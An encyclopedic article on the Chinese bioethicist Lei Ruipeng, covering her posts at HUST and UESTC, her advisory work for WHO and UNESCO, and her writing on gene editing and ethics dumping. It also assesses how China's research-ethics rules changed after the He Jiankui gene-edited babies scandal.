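# Lei Ruipeng: Career, Writings and Policy Work of a Chinese Bioethicist

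## Education, university posts and advisory roles

Lei Ruipeng (雷瑞鹏) is a Chinese philosopher who works on the ethics of medicine, health policy and the life sciences. She is a professor at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China (UESTC) in Chengdu, and until 2023 she taught at Huazhong University of Science and Technology (HUST) in Wuhan. Readers outside China know her mainly for "Reboot ethics governance in China", a commentary on which she was first author. *Nature* published it in May 2019, less than six months after a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies.

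The philosopher Qiu Renzong, who later became Lei's co-author, writes in his introduction to the subject, *生命伦理学* ("Bioethics"), that bioethics took shape in the United States in the 1960s and then in Europe. The Chinese name means "life ethics", and the field mostly concerns human life, though Qiu allows it to cover animals, plants and ecosystems. Typical questions are whether a patient has really agreed to a treatment, who should get scarce care in an epidemic, and what a laboratory may do to an embryo. Much of the practical work is ethics review, in which a committee checks a research plan before and during a study to protect the people it affects. In *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry*, the science writer Jane Qiu (2026) dates the field's arrival in China to the late 1980s and describes a series of scandals since, including the unproven stem-cell therapies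 that drew patients to China in 2006.

In the worst known of these scandals, He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 the birth of twin girls from embryos whose DNA he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. The fathers in his trial had HIV, and he said he wanted to make the children resistant to the virus. He paid each couple 280,000 yuan (about $40,000) to keep the trial secret. A third child, from another couple, was born in 2019. The university dismissed He Jiankui that January, and in December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. In The Hastings Center's *Chinese Bioethicists*, an essay written just after the verdict, Lei and Qiu Renzong explained that the charge was chosen because neither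 he nor his accomplices had a medical licence and no other crime in Chinese law fitted what they had done. The National Health Commission also banned them for life from work in assisted reproduction.

### From a science degree to a chair in Chengdu

According to *Lei Ruipeng*, her profile on UESTC's website, Lei completed a Bachelor of Science at Huazhong Normal University (now called Central China Normal University in English) in Wuhan, where she studied from 1990 to 1994. She then spent four years as a teaching assistant at Henan Petroleum Staff and Workers University, an adult college for employees of Chinese state industry. In 1998 she returned to Huazhong Normal for a master's degree in philosophy, which she finished in 2001.

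That year she joined HUST as a lecturer and began a four-year doctorate there, which she completed in 2005. During its last two years she also held a research fellowship at Harvard, in a program on ethics in international biomedical and health research. The fellowship is the first entry in her record that is clearly in bioethics. HUST made her an associate professor in 2005 and a full professor in 2015. The HUST reporter Wang (2019) noted in *Nature Publish Commentary on the Ethics Governance of Science and Technology* that by May 2019 she was executive director of the university's Center for Bioethics, which was part of the philosophy department.

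Lei, a science graduate at an oil-industry college, turned to philosophy in 1998 and to medical ethics by 2003. The only evidence for these moves is the dates of Lei's posts, and Lei's reasons for changing fields are unclear.

Lei left HUST in 2023, but the *Nature* commentary, her biography at the Hastings Center (a bioethics research institute in New York State) and most of her press interviews in English date from her Wuhan years and give HUST as her affiliation. UESTC lists her as a professor at HUST from 2015 to 2023 and lists no visiting or honorary post there afterwards. Her current ties to Wuhan seem to be through local committees.

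In Chengdu, Lei belongs to UESTC's Advanced Institute of Humanities and Social Sciences and directs the university's Research Center for Science and Technology Ethics Governance. UESTC's *Dr. Lei Ruipeng* (2025) already lists her as the center's director. She uses "ethics governance" to mean the rules, bodies, penalties and training by which a country keeps research within ethical limits. By November 2025 she was also vice dean of the institute, according to UESTC's *Professor Lei Ruipeng from AI-HSS Moderates Thematic Session* (2025). (The "AI" stands for "Advanced Institute".) Another university report from 2025 also attaches her to the School of Marxism. Such schools teach the compulsory political courses at Chinese universities and employ many philosophers.

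### Collaborators

Qiu Renzong directed the HUST Center for Bioethics while Lei was its executive director. In January 2020 Qiu also headed the Institute of Bioethics at Renmin University in Beijing, so Lei probably ran the Wuhan center day to day. Qiu was also the corresponding author of the *Nature* commentary.

The two of them published their essay on He's sentence within about two weeks of the verdict. A few weeks later they wrote about China's handling of the new coronavirus, and The Hastings Center's *Hastings Responds to the Coronavirus Epidemic* (2020), a newsletter of 5 February, summarized what they had written. They criticized the lack of openness in the first weeks, above all in mid-January, when it was customary to praise the government's achievements. They gave the government credit for banning the wild animal trade and called for action against discrimination towards people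 from Wuhan, where Lei then worked.

Qiu was still commenting on research ethics in 2026. That summer an article in *Science* revealed that a six-year-old girl had died after a gene-editing trial in March 2025, and that the researchers had left her death out of their paper in *Nature*. In a Caixin interview, *对话｜邱仁宗：临床研究参与者的安全永远是第一位* ("The safety of clinical research participants always comes first", 2026), Qiu said the researchers had failed to put the girl's safety first and the ethics committee had become a rubber stamp.

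Lei's co-authors on the 2019 commentary included Zhai Xiaomei, who led the bioethics center at Peking Union Medical College in Beijing, and Zhu Wei of Fudan University in Shanghai. Lei has also worked on public discussion of the gene-edited children with Joy Zhang, a sociologist at the University of Kent in England who studies how China governs science.

### Advisory roles

Lei's first international office was vice president of the Asian Bioethics Association, which she held from 2010 to 2015. She is also a fellow of the Hastings Center, an honor for people whose work has shaped the field, which carries no rule-making power.

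The records disagree about when Lei became a Hastings Center fellow. UESTC gives 2018. But The Hastings Center's *New Hastings Center Fellows Elected* lists her in a group of 12 that includes the sociologist Jenny Reardon, and McNulty (2020), in *Jenny Reardon, a leading voice in the field of genomics*, dates the announcement of that group to 22 January 2020. The essay on He's sentence, which mentions an upcoming meeting on 12 January, describes Lei as "newly elected". HUST's news report of May 2019 listed her Harvard fellowship and her Asian vice presidency but did not mention the Hastings Center. So 2018 is almost certainly a mistake, and she was elected in late 2019 or at the very start of 2020.

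Since her move to Chengdu she has appeared at several international meetings on new technologies:

- In February 2025 she went to the summit in California that marked 50 years since the Asilomar conference, where scientists had agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA. She presented a Declaration on Ethical Governance of Synthetic Biology (the design and building of new biological parts and organisms). UESTC's *Professor Lei Ruipeng Attends Asilomar Conference 50th Anniversary Meeting* (2025) credits her with reaching a "value consensus" with the international academic community. That is a university describing its own professor, and it cites no endorsement by the summit or its roughly 300 participants.
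- In May 2025 the Chinese government appointed her to a week of expert talks in Paris on UNESCO's draft recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, meaning devices that read or alter activity in the nervous system. She proposed revisions, though UESTC's *Professor Lei Ruipeng Attends UNESCO International Conference on Ethics of Neurotechnology* (2025) does not specify them. UNESCO's member states adopted the recommendation that November.
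- In autumn 2025 she moderated a session on synthetic biology in the Global South at the conference of iGEM, an international student competition in the field. The panel discussed how present arrangements shut poorer countries out of decisions about the technology.

Of these, the UNESCO talks come closest to formal influence, because she spoke there as her government's appointee on a text that states would adopt.

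Inside China the list is longer. These are the national and local roles in her UESTC profile:

| Level | Body | Role | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | Chinese Association for Dialectics of Nature | Deputy director and secretary-general, bioethics committee | 2018– |
| National | Chinese Association for Dialectics of Nature | Deputy director, committee on science, technology and public policy | 2023– |
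| National | Chinese Ethics Association | Deputy director, health ethics committee | 2018– |
| National | Chinese Ethics Association | Deputy director, science and technology ethics committee | 2021– |
| National | Chinese Medical Association | Council member, medical ethics committee | 2018– |
| National | Chinese Society for Biotechnology | Member, synthetic biology branch | 2018– |
| National | Chinese Association of Medical Biotechnology | Standing member, synthetic biology branch | 2019– |
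| National | National Institute of Health Medical Big Data | Member, expert advisory committee | 2019– |
| National | China Association for Science and Technology | Member, ethics committee under its United Nations consultative committee | 2023– |
| National | China Association for Human Health Science and Technology | Special advisor, organ and tissue donation committee | 2023– |
| Hubei | Hubei Association for Science and Technology | Member, consultation and publicity committee | 2017–2022 |
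| Hubei | Hubei Ethics Association | Vice president | 2021– |
| Hubei | Hubei Association for Dialectics of Nature | Executive vice president | 2022– |
| Hubei | Hubei Medical Ethics Expert Committee | Deputy director | 2022– |
| Wuhan | Wuhan Medical Ethics Expert Committee | Deputy director | 2018– |
| Wuhan | Wuhan National Biobank | Deputy director, ethics committee | 2019– |

Most of the national bodies are learned societies. "Dialectics of nature" is the Marxist name under which the philosophy of science developed in China, and the association of that name is the field's main national society. Its bioethics committee is probably what Wang called the "Chinese Society for Bioethics" when he listed Lei as holding the same two offices there. Societies like these hold conferences and draft advice for officials, but they have no power to stop a research study.

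The provincial committee has more to do with actual research. Under national rules of 2016, provincial expert committees guide, inspect and assess the ethics committees that approve or reject individual studies at hospitals and institutes in their area. A biobank stores human tissue samples and the data attached to them, and its ethics committee deals with matters such as donors' consent and researchers' access.

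Five of the sixteen roles began in 2018, but most of them probably predate the gene-editing scandal, which began when He Jiankui made his announcement in the last week of November. Some roles are listed without an end date, which is only weak evidence that Lei still holds them. One is on a committee in Wuhan, about 1,000 kilometers from Chengdu, where Lei is now based.

### The WHO group and the vaccine passport

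Her most prominent international role is with the World Health Organization's Working Group on Ethics and COVID-19, which WHO set up in February 2020 to advise member states and its own technical staff on the ethical questions of the pandemic. WHO lists Lei as a member, and the Brazilian physician Beatriz Thomé and Ross Upshur of the University of Toronto as co-chairs. Lei has said she took part from the first month.

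According to WHO, the group drew up emergency procedures so that ethics committees could review COVID-19 studies quickly, and advised on how to share out scarce care and on digital contact tracing. It also set criteria for challenge studies, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment. On 26 April 2023 WHO renamed the group the Expert Group on Ethics & Governance of Infectious Disease Outbreaks and other Emergencies. Its new terms of reference cover outbreaks and health emergencies in general, including preparation for them.

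One of its subjects was the immunity certificate, or "immunity passport", which exempts people from restrictions because they are immune. Lei and 16 co-authors wrote *Immunity certification for COVID-19* (Voo, Reis and colleagues, 2021), a paper in WHO's *Bulletin* on certificates for people who had recovered from the disease. The group also signed a commentary on certificates for vaccinated people, *COVID-19 vaccination certificates and lifting public health and social measures* (Voo, Smith and colleagues, 2022).

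In June 2021, Lei told the *Global Times*, a Chinese newspaper in the *People's Daily* group, that it was too early for the European Union's new digital travel certificate (*WHO should set standards for vaccine passport amid risky Europe plan*, 2021). The certificate showed that a traveler had been vaccinated, had recovered from COVID-19 or had tested negative within 72 hours. Seven EU countries had just begun to issue it, and the other members were to follow on 1 July. The headline called Lei a "WHO expert", but she was giving her own view, since members of WHO advisory groups do not speak for the organization.

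She gave her reasons two days later in a longer interview, Global Times' *China could consider issuing vaccine passports by end of this year* (2021). WHO had proposed three scientific conditions. Researchers must know how much protection the immune response gives and the minimum time it lasts, and tests must be able to identify who is immune. She thought these conditions had not been met. Some vaccinated people had caught the virus, and researchers did not know whether they could pass it on. She argued that letting vaccinated people travel freely on that evidence risked a new round of international spread, like the one early in the pandemic when governments had relaxed too soon.

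Her ethical objections would have applied even if the science had been better. Rich countries had far more vaccine than poor ones, so a passport would reward people for where they lived. Some people might forge a certificate or get infected on purpose to qualify for one. She also argued that freedom of movement should not depend on a certificate if masks and distancing could cut the risk as well, and that governments issuing certificates owed support to the people left under restrictions.

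Lei did not oppose the passports in principle. She wanted WHO to set up a committee of scientists and ethicists to write the standards and review them regularly. Countries that were ready could then recognize each other's certificates under WHO's guidance. She thought China might begin issuing its own once enough people were fully vaccinated, which she hoped would happen by the end of 2021.

The argument has two weak spots. The European certificate also accepted a recent negative test, to which her doubts about vaccines do not apply. And if nobody knew how well or how long vaccination protected people, China's certificates would have had the same problem as Europe's. She partly addressed this second problem by proposing rapid tests for travelers arriving in China.

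She was right to worry about transmission, since vaccinated people did catch and spread the Delta and Omicron variants. Her timetable for China was far too optimistic, as the country kept its quarantine for arrivals until January 2023. The standard developed in the opposite way from what she had proposed. The European Union built its system first, and in June 2023 WHO adopted it as the basis for a global network of digital health certificates.

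## Books and papers on the ethics of new biomedical technologies

Lei writes mostly about medical technologies whose effects nobody can yet predict well. UESTC credits her with more than 100 papers, in Chinese philosophy journals and in English ones such as *Bioethics* and the *Hastings Center Report*, and lists five books:

- *Xenotransplantation: Philosophical Reflection and Ethical Issues* (People's Publishing House), on moving organs or tissue between species
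- *Human Genome Editing: Science, Ethics and Governance* (Peking Union Medical College Press, 2019)
- *Contemporary Research in Bioethics*, in two volumes (Science and Technology of China Press)
- *Research on Ethical Governance of Emerging Technologies in China* (from the same publisher)
- *Dr. Golem: How to Understand Medicine* (Shanghai People's Publishing House)

The last is almost certainly a translation of Collins and Pinch's *Dr. Golem* (2005), which compares medicine to the golem of Jewish legend, a clay creature that is strong, clumsy and unaware of how little it understands.

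Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Governance of Gene Editing Technology*, cite the gene-editing book under the names of Lei, Zhai Xiaomei, Zhu Wei and others. The *Nature* commentary of May 2019 lists the same three names first, in the same order. The book came out during a rush of Chinese articles on the ethics and regulation of human genome editing. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (2025) counts fewer than 10 such articles for 2015 and 205 for 2019 in CNKI, China's largest academic database.

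### Gene editing and the "ethics first" argument

The clearest example of Lei's way of arguing is *Lessons From the He Jiankui Incident*, a short essay she wrote with Zhai and Qiu Renzong, published in *Issues in Science and Technology* in summer 2019. It criticizes the "proactionary principle" of the transhumanist philosopher Max More, who wants people to be free to experiment with new technologies unless someone can show good reason to stop them. Lei and her co-authors accept a permissive approach for some technologies that people have long experience with. They reject it for technologies such as gene editing and synthetic biology, because the harms could be very large and fall on future generations, the effects are hard to foresee, and some of the ethical problems have no precedent. They instead propose *lunli xianxing* ("ethics first"), which means working out provisional rules before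 a project starts and revising them as knowledge grows.

Their example of a problem without precedent is artificial intelligence in medicine. Programs that search medical data can help doctors diagnose disease earlier and help officials track outbreaks. But when the data classify people by race, sex or income, the predictions can reflect racist or sexist assumptions. Past behavior may also be a poor guide to how people will act in an event like a new epidemic. This discussion takes up only one paragraph and is not a developed position on AI, and no fuller discussion by Lei has been found.

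The essay discusses the gene-edited twins at greater length. Editing an embryo can change genes other than the intended one, which is hard to check, and the effect on the child's development is almost impossible to know. Even an experiment on people would not settle much. If the twins never catch HIV, nobody can be sure that the edit protected them. Nobody can say whether it left them more vulnerable to other infections, or how it will affect their own children. No one could therefore weigh the risks against the benefits, and the parents could not give valid consent because the scientists could not give them adequate information.

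This is a strong case against He Jiankui, but its implications for later attempts are less clear. Better sequencing may solve the problem of unintended edits, but the effects on grandchildren can't be known until they are born. Read strictly, the argument would rule out heritable editing forever. It would also have ruled out the first test-tube baby in 1978, because her doctors could not have known her long-term health. A defender could reply that in vitro fertilization gave that couple a child they could not otherwise have had, while the twins gained very little, since doctors already had safer ways to keep a father's HIV from his child. That reply seems right, but it depends mainly on how small the benefit was and much less on uncertainty.

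In *Ethical and Governance Challenges Raised by Human Genome Editing*, his slides for the Hong Kong summit where He Jiankui spoke, Qiu (2018) classed He's experiment as enhancement, the kind of editing with the weakest ethical justification, because the embryos carried no disease for the edit to cure.

Lei and Qiu (2020) covered the subject at greater length in *Ethical and regulatory issues in human gene editing*. They discuss criteria for judging an action, then ask whether scientists may edit human embryos in the laboratory and whether heritable genome editing, meaning changes that pass to later generations, is justifiable. The main tests in the 2019 essay were whether anyone could weigh the risks against the benefits and whether the parents could give valid consent.

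In 2015, Huang Junjiu's team in Guangzhou reported that it had edited human embryos. The embryos had three sets of chromosomes instead of two and could not have developed into children, and the team used them within 14 days of fertilization. In later work, Lei cites the 2020 paper to support the view that these facts make Huang's experiment fundamentally different from He Jiankui's. She therefore seems to accept embryo editing in the laboratory within limits, though Huang's case does not show what she would allow with embryos that could become babies. Qiu had made a similar distinction in a lecture printed in Japanese in *Hikaku Hōgaku*, Waseda University's comparative law journal. He wanted basic research to come first, would allow editing of a patient's body cells, and would ban germline editing "at present".

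Lei and Qiu go through the arguments for and against heritable editing. Their references include the philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Michael Sandel, who both object to parents designing their children, and Joel Feinberg, who argued that a child has a right to an open future. They then turn to building an ethical framework for heritable editing, which suggests that they don't think it wrong in all circumstances. Their position is probably that it should not be done yet, which leaves open what evidence would be enough to allow it.

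### Ethics dumping

In August 2023 Lei and her colleagues Liao and Ma published a paper on ethics dumping, the problem that strict rules in one country do not help much if the research can move to another. Liao wrote the text and Lei supervised and edited it, so the paper is better evidence of the views of Lei's group than of Lei's own phrasing.

The term "ethics dumping" came out of the European Union's Horizon 2020 research program in 2013. The European Commission used it for research that European organizations do outside the EU in ways Europe would not accept. Liao, Ma and Lei apply it to rich countries generally. They include both researchers who go abroad to escape a ban at home and researchers who do harm abroad because they know too little about the place or about ethics.

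Of their four cases, the head transplant planned in Harbin best illustrates the mechanism. The Italian surgeon Sergio Canavero wanted to give a patient a donor's entire body. Surgeons would cool both heads to 12–15°C and cut through both necks and spinal cords with an extremely sharp blade. They would join the patient's cord to the donor's with polyethylene glycol, a compound meant to fuse the cut cells, and then reconnect the muscles and blood supply. The patient would be in a coma for about a month while electric shocks stimulated the spinal cord. Canavero predicted that the patient would wake up able to move and speak.

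Canavero first took the plan to his university in Turin, which fired him. He knew no country in Europe or North America would approve it. In China he found a partner, Ren Xiaoping of Harbin Medical University, who had experience with head transplants in monkeys. The two surgeons practiced on two corpses and told the press that the operation had succeeded. Doctors, lawyers and ethicists in China and abroad objected, and China's National Health Commission stopped the clinical trial before it began.

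Lei also wrote about the operation in a co-authored 2019 paper on personal identity. Its title is a question about who benefits. If the person who wakes up is the donor or somebody new, the surgeons have not saved the patient.

The paper counts Harbin as a success for Chinese oversight, but the same commission did not stop He Jiankui. An obvious difference is that Canavero sought publicity and He worked in secret. The Issues in Science and Technology essay criticizes He for never publishing his animal experiments and says that doing so would have alerted his colleagues to watch him.

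The other cases fit the definition less well. In 2008 Tang Guangwen of Tufts University in Massachusetts illegally brought roughly a kilogram of Golden Rice into China. Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Tang tested it on primary school pupils in Hunan without informed consent from them or their guardians. Greenpeace exposed the study in 2012. The authorities punished Tang's Chinese collaborators, and each child received 80,000 yuan. The paper exaggerates when it says that 72 children ate the rice every day for 21 days. The official Chinese inquiry found that 25 of them ate it, at a single lunch.

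The Berlin Heart case began in April 2004, when a 12-year-old with a failing heart entered Shanghai East Hospital. According to the paper, a German-Chinese doctor without a Chinese surgical license helped persuade the parents to accept an artificial heart that China had not approved. The hospital also gave the child a stem-cell "treatment" when such therapies were still being tested in animals, and took spinal fluid and muscle cells for a research project with Yale University. The child died 15 months later. The central wrong was passing off an experiment as treatment, which a hospital can do without any foreign partner.

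The gene-edited babies are the best-known case but the one that least fits the description of ethics dumping. He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, broke Chinese rules in China with money he had raised himself. The argument for calling this ethics dumping depends on the Americans who knew. Michael Deem of Rice University, who had supervised He's doctorate, was present when He explained the trial to couples. Stephen Quake of Stanford, He's postdoctoral supervisor, knew of the plan and did not intervene. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello, who advised He's company, congratulated him and asked not to hear more. Deem's lawyers have denied that he did any human research on the project, and Stanford cleared Quake of wrongdoing in 2019. Even if the paper's account is entirely true, it mostly shows foreigners failing to stop an experiment, and only Deem's role comes close to exporting one.

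When the paper turns to causes, it looks mainly at China:

- Some researchers believe that science has no forbidden areas, or that looser rules will let China "overtake on a curve", a phrase from motor racing.
- Universities and funders reward publications above almost everything else. The paper traces part of this to China's history of foreign invasion, which left a belief that science would save the nation.
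- The rules that He Jiankui broke were departmental regulations and guidelines with little or no penalty attached.
- Some ethics committees, particularly in small and private hospitals, lack expertise or give way to researchers and investors.

This diagnosis is more useful than the label "ethics dumping" suggests, because China can change these things on its own. But the paper stretches the label. Its examples of researchers who used ethics dumping to get sensational results include Hwang Woo Suk, a cloning scientist who did his discredited work in his own country, South Korea.

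Liao, Ma and Lei's most concrete proposal draws on Japan, where an institution's own committee reviews ordinary studies but the national government must also confirm high-risk ones, such as gene editing and research on embryos. They want China to keep a list of high-risk research, have regional committees review anything on it, and send what those committees approve to the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee. This would have made it harder for He Jiankui to proceed, since he relied on forged review documents from a single hospital, but it would not catch a scientist who never applied for review.

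The paper also recommends specialist working groups under the national committee, university courses in ethics governance, and legal provisions for penalties and compensation. It proposes a state-led group to protect the three gene-edited children, modeled on Britain's Warnock Committee. The Warnock Committee is a poor model for this purpose because it first met four years after the birth of the first test-tube baby, and its job was to write policy on fertility treatment and embryo research, not to look after a particular child.

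### Qiu's objection to "Chinese bioethics"

*Is Chinese Bioethics Ready to Move Forward from the CRISPR Baby Scandal?*, an essay Lei wrote with Joy Zhang for The Hastings Center that March, left out ethics dumping. In a signed reader comment below it, Qiu Renzong called the essay informative but said it had missed one of the causes of such scandals. He cited unproven stem-cell therapies, Golden Rice, the head transplant plan and Deem's part in the He Jiankui case. Liao, Ma and Lei submitted their paper, which discusses most of the same cases, on 30 April, within two months of the essay. Whether Qiu's comment influenced the paper is unknown.

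Qiu also disliked the phrase "Chinese bioethics". He wrote that nobody talks about Chinese physics, and asked why bioethics should be different. Zhang and Lei seem to have used the phrase only to mean the people who do bioethics in China. Qiu was worried about a handful of scholars who want to "rebuild" the field on Confucian principles. They consider the bioethics now taught in China Western because its principles of doing good and avoiding harm, respecting persons, and being just came from the West.

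The dispute matters most for consent. The Hong Kong philosopher Ruiping Fan, for example, has argued that in East Asia the family, rather than the individual patient, is the proper decision-maker. If he is right, requiring consent only from the patient applies a foreign custom to East Asia as if it were universal.

Lei's substantive view is close to Qiu's, whatever she calls the field. In the Issues in Science and Technology essay, she, Zhai and Qiu deny that an unbridgeable gap separates Chinese culture from international guidelines, and say that cultural difference is no excuse for rejecting them. They note that Chinese scholars helped to draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and UNESCO's declaration on the human genome. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, since a few delegates can agree to a text that many people at home would not. The 2023 paper adds that China should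 learn from Western practice but fit its own institutions to Chinese conditions.

Qiu's two complaints also support each other. Anyone who condemns the Golden Rice study as ethics dumping must think that researchers owe children in Hunan what they owe children in Massachusetts. If each culture had its own standards, it would be hard to object to moving a study to a place that allows it. A Confucian could fairly answer that family consent need not be a lower standard, and that the Golden Rice study fails it too, because Tang did not properly inform the families. The problem arises when someone uses culture to justify less protection, and the shared principles make that harder to do.

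### Funded research

Lei's large grants are for synthetic biology and medical data. UESTC names her as chief expert on four projects. The first, from 2018, was funded by the National Key R&D Program, one of the state's main research funds, and dealt with ethical, policy and regulatory frameworks for synthetic biology. The grant also paid for the paper on ethics dumping. The most direct result on synthetic biology is an ethical framework for governing its risks, which Lei and five colleagues published in 2023.

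In 2019 the National Social Science Fund gave her a major project on the philosophy of biobanks in the age of big data. Biobanks complicate the idea of consent that she relies on elsewhere, because donors often agree to research that nobody has thought of yet. The Guangzhou National Laboratory has since commissioned her to study the ethics governance of biomedical big data.

A second National Key R&D project on synthetic biology began in 2024 to construct the ethical framework and policy system that the first was meant to research. The declaration on synthetic biology that Lei took to California in February 2025 is probably part of this work and is its most visible product so far.

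## The 2019 proposals for research oversight and the rules that followed

Lei set out her main proposals for regulation in "Reboot ethics governance in China", the May 2019 *Nature* commentary she wrote with Zhai Xiaomei, Zhu Wei and Qiu Renzong. They called for an overhaul of how China regulates, monitors and registers biomedical experiments. China has since changed many of its rules, mostly in the direction they wanted, though some of the changes had begun before they wrote the commentary.

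### What the four authors thought was wrong

They criticized He Jiankui for his secrecy, but they also blamed the system that had encouraged him. In *Chinese bioethicists call for 'reboot' of biomedical regulation*, Jon Cohen (2019) reported their complaint that researchers who can claim to be first in Asia or the world get disproportionate rewards in peer review, hiring and funding. They also thought scientists sometimes moved a technique into patients without solid basic research behind it. He's experiment fits this description well, since it offered the twins very little but made him the first person to produce gene-edited babies.

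Their second complaint was about oversight, which several ministries shared in a system the authors called "fragmented and hampered by staff incompetence or resistance". They wanted the State Council, China's cabinet, to take charge. They also did not trust scientists to police themselves. According to Wang Xiaodong's 2019 *China Daily* report, *Bioethics experts call for more oversight*, they argued that market pressures give scientists conflicts of interest, which makes regulation from above crucial.

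The authors put forward six remedies, which the HUST reporter Wang summarized that month:

1. Regulation. Government departments should write ethical norms and interim rules for a new technology before anyone develops or uses it, with help from scientists and bioethicists. Severe penalties, including a ban on doing research, should back the rules.
2. A national registry. Before a trial starts, researchers should have to pass an ethics review and enter the protocol, the approval and the names of all the scientists and institutions in a register open to the public.
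3. Monitoring. The National Health Commission should supervise every gene-editing center and fertility clinic in the country, public or private, and check their trials, approvals and consent procedures.
4. Shared information. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences should supply institutions and would-be volunteers with the current rules, proper consent procedures and the latest science. This would also help researchers to spot illegal work by others.
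5. Ethics training, for students and researchers and also for science journalists.
6. An end to discrimination against disabled people, including by the few scholars who class them as "dysgenic".

The authors considered the last remedy a necessary condition for allowing gene editing at all. If people regard disabled people as inferior or a burden, that prejudice will affect which genes they judge worth removing.

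None of the six remedies would do much about the first complaint. Training might make some researchers less eager to be first, but universities and funders could keep rewarding them for being first.

In *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, Lei and her co-authors also discussed 11 conditions under which heritable editing could enter medical practice. One is continued reassessment of the benefits and risks to health and society. They also wrote that scientists in a country without adequate regulation should not attempt it.

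### Reception abroad

Among foreign bioethicists, Alta Charo of the University of Wisconsin told Cohen it was remarkable that the four had published in such a prominent place, and Arthur Caplan of New York University called the article "courageous". Scientific American's editorial *China Needs Stronger Ethical Safeguards in Biomedicine* praised the article's "extraordinary clarity and forthrightness".

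The article was blunt but hardly an act of dissent. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, covered it within days, and Zhai told Wang Xiaodong that one reason for publishing in *Nature* was to show the resolve of the government and of Chinese ethicists. Qiu took more of a risk in an email interview with Cohen. He complained that the authorities had not disclosed who was investigating He Jiankui or how. Qiu did not believe the government as such had been involved, but he could not rule out that some officials had.

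### The rules that followed

Officials had started work on new rules before the commentary appeared. Within a couple of months of He's announcement, the National Health Commission began to revise its 2016 rules on ethics review. In February 2019 it issued draft regulations that would have required researchers to get its approval before any clinical study of gene editing, stem cells or organ transplants between species. Huang Jiefu, a former vice-minister of health, had also told *China Daily* that the authorities were considering a national ethics committee.

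Scientists had already debated review at more than one level for some time without reaching agreement, according to Zhai, who supported the idea in Zhang Zhihao's February newspaper report, *Ethics reviews need upgrade, experts say* (2019). In their Issues in Science and Technology essay that summer, Lei, Zhai and Qiu called the commission's draft encouraging but insufficient. They wanted local and national committees, as well as the researcher's own institution, to approve each project.

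In December 2020 China created a criminal offense of illegally editing or cloning embryos, which covers implanting a gene-edited embryo. A future court would therefore not have to rely on the charge of practicing medicine without a license.

The leadership approved a plan for the national committee in July 2019. Zhang and Lei date its founding to 2020, while *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* gives October 2021. In March 2022, the General Offices of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council clarified its role in *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022). Under these Opinions, the committee guides and coordinates, the Ministry of Science and Technology runs its secretariat, and each ministry continues to supervise its own field. Hospitals, universities and companies have the main responsibility for their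 own research.

The committee never provided the central control that Lei and her co-authors had asked for, and in 2023 it lost its administrative function. According to a commentary in BioNews, it changed from an "advisory and coordinating organ" of the State Council to an "academic expert committee". The commentator took this to mean that the government thought the committee had completed its mission.

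In July 2024 the committee's medical branch issued guidelines on human genome editing. They forbid any clinical research on heritable editing for now, but would allow officials to consider it once scientists have solved the safety problems and society broadly agrees. Zhai, a key author, said the aim was to "leave an opening" for such research. The guidelines also call for a balance between precaution and the proactionary principle, a principle that Zhai, Lei and Qiu had rejected for this technology five years earlier. It is not known whether Lei has also changed her mind.

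The seven main proposals, including State Council control, have fared as follows:

| Proposal | Result | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in advance, with severe penalties | Mostly adopted | New crime in 2020 and named penalties in 2023, but the fertility-treatment rules of 2001 were still unrevised in May 2025 |
| National registry | Adopted in part | Researchers must file a record, but no authority has to approve it |
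| National monitoring of gene-editing and fertility centers | Adopted in part | Ethics review covers more institutions, but local authorities and the institutions themselves do most of the supervising |
| Information from the two academies | Mostly left out | The Opinions ask learned societies to spread knowledge of ethics, but set up no service for volunteers |
| Ethics training | Adopted | Universities and research institutions must provide it, though the 2024 guidelines leave open who is qualified to teach it |
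| End to discrimination against disabled people | Left out | The Opinions contain only a general clause against discrimination |
| Control by the State Council | Adopted in part, then weakened | Its general office co-issued the Opinions, but ministries kept their powers and the committee lost its administrative role |

The omission of disability matters in practice. The BioNews commentator pointed to Chinese gene therapy for congenital deafness, in a country with over 27 million deaf people and reportedly one lawyer who uses sign language. The 2024 guidelines call for researchers to compare a new therapy with other therapies for safety, effectiveness, access and cost, but not to consider whether better support for disabled people would help more.

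### Lei's own verdict on the 2023 Measures

The revision of the 2016 rules, which the commission had expected to finish in 2019, came out in February 2023. Lei had given a series of expert consultations during the drafting, and a few weeks after the release she and Joy Zhang assessed the result in their essay for The Hastings Center. They called the 2023 Measures arguably the most important national legislation on bioethics since 2018 but found serious gaps.

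They welcomed the wider scope of ethics review, which now covers research on human cells, embryos, health records and behavior, and applies to universities and institutes that work with industry as well as to hospitals. They also welcomed the list of punishable acts, which includes forging an ethics approval or using one hospital's approval for research at another, as He Jiankui had done. Institutions must also give their ethics committees enough money and staff.

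Zhang and Lei's first concern was privately funded research, which the Measures do not directly address. Companies also collect health data and may have no ethics committee of their own.

Their second concern was Article 32, which exempts studies from review if they use public data, anonymized biological information or existing samples within the donor's original consent, unless they involve embryos, germ cells or reproduction. Zhang and Lei accepted that codes of conduct in hospitals and universities would restrain such studies for now, but they feared the exemption would become a loophole as research moves outside those institutions. This seems a less urgent problem than the first. American rules also exempt much research on public or de-identified data, and reviewing all of it would leave committees less time for dangerous experiments.

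The third gap concerns the national database, where researchers must put their studies on record (*bei'an*). Zhang and Lei distinguish this from registration, which requires an authority to review and approve the entry.

He Jiankui's registry entry shows why the difference matters. He had sent a paper on the twins to *Nature*, which requires authors to register clinical trials. According to MIT Technology Review, on 8 November 2018 he posted a description of the trial, its ethics approval and genetic data on the twins to the Chinese Clinical Trial Registry. No authority reviewed the entry. An official who checked the approval with the hospital might have discovered that it was forged. Instead, a journalist found the documents, and the magazine broke the story on 25 November.

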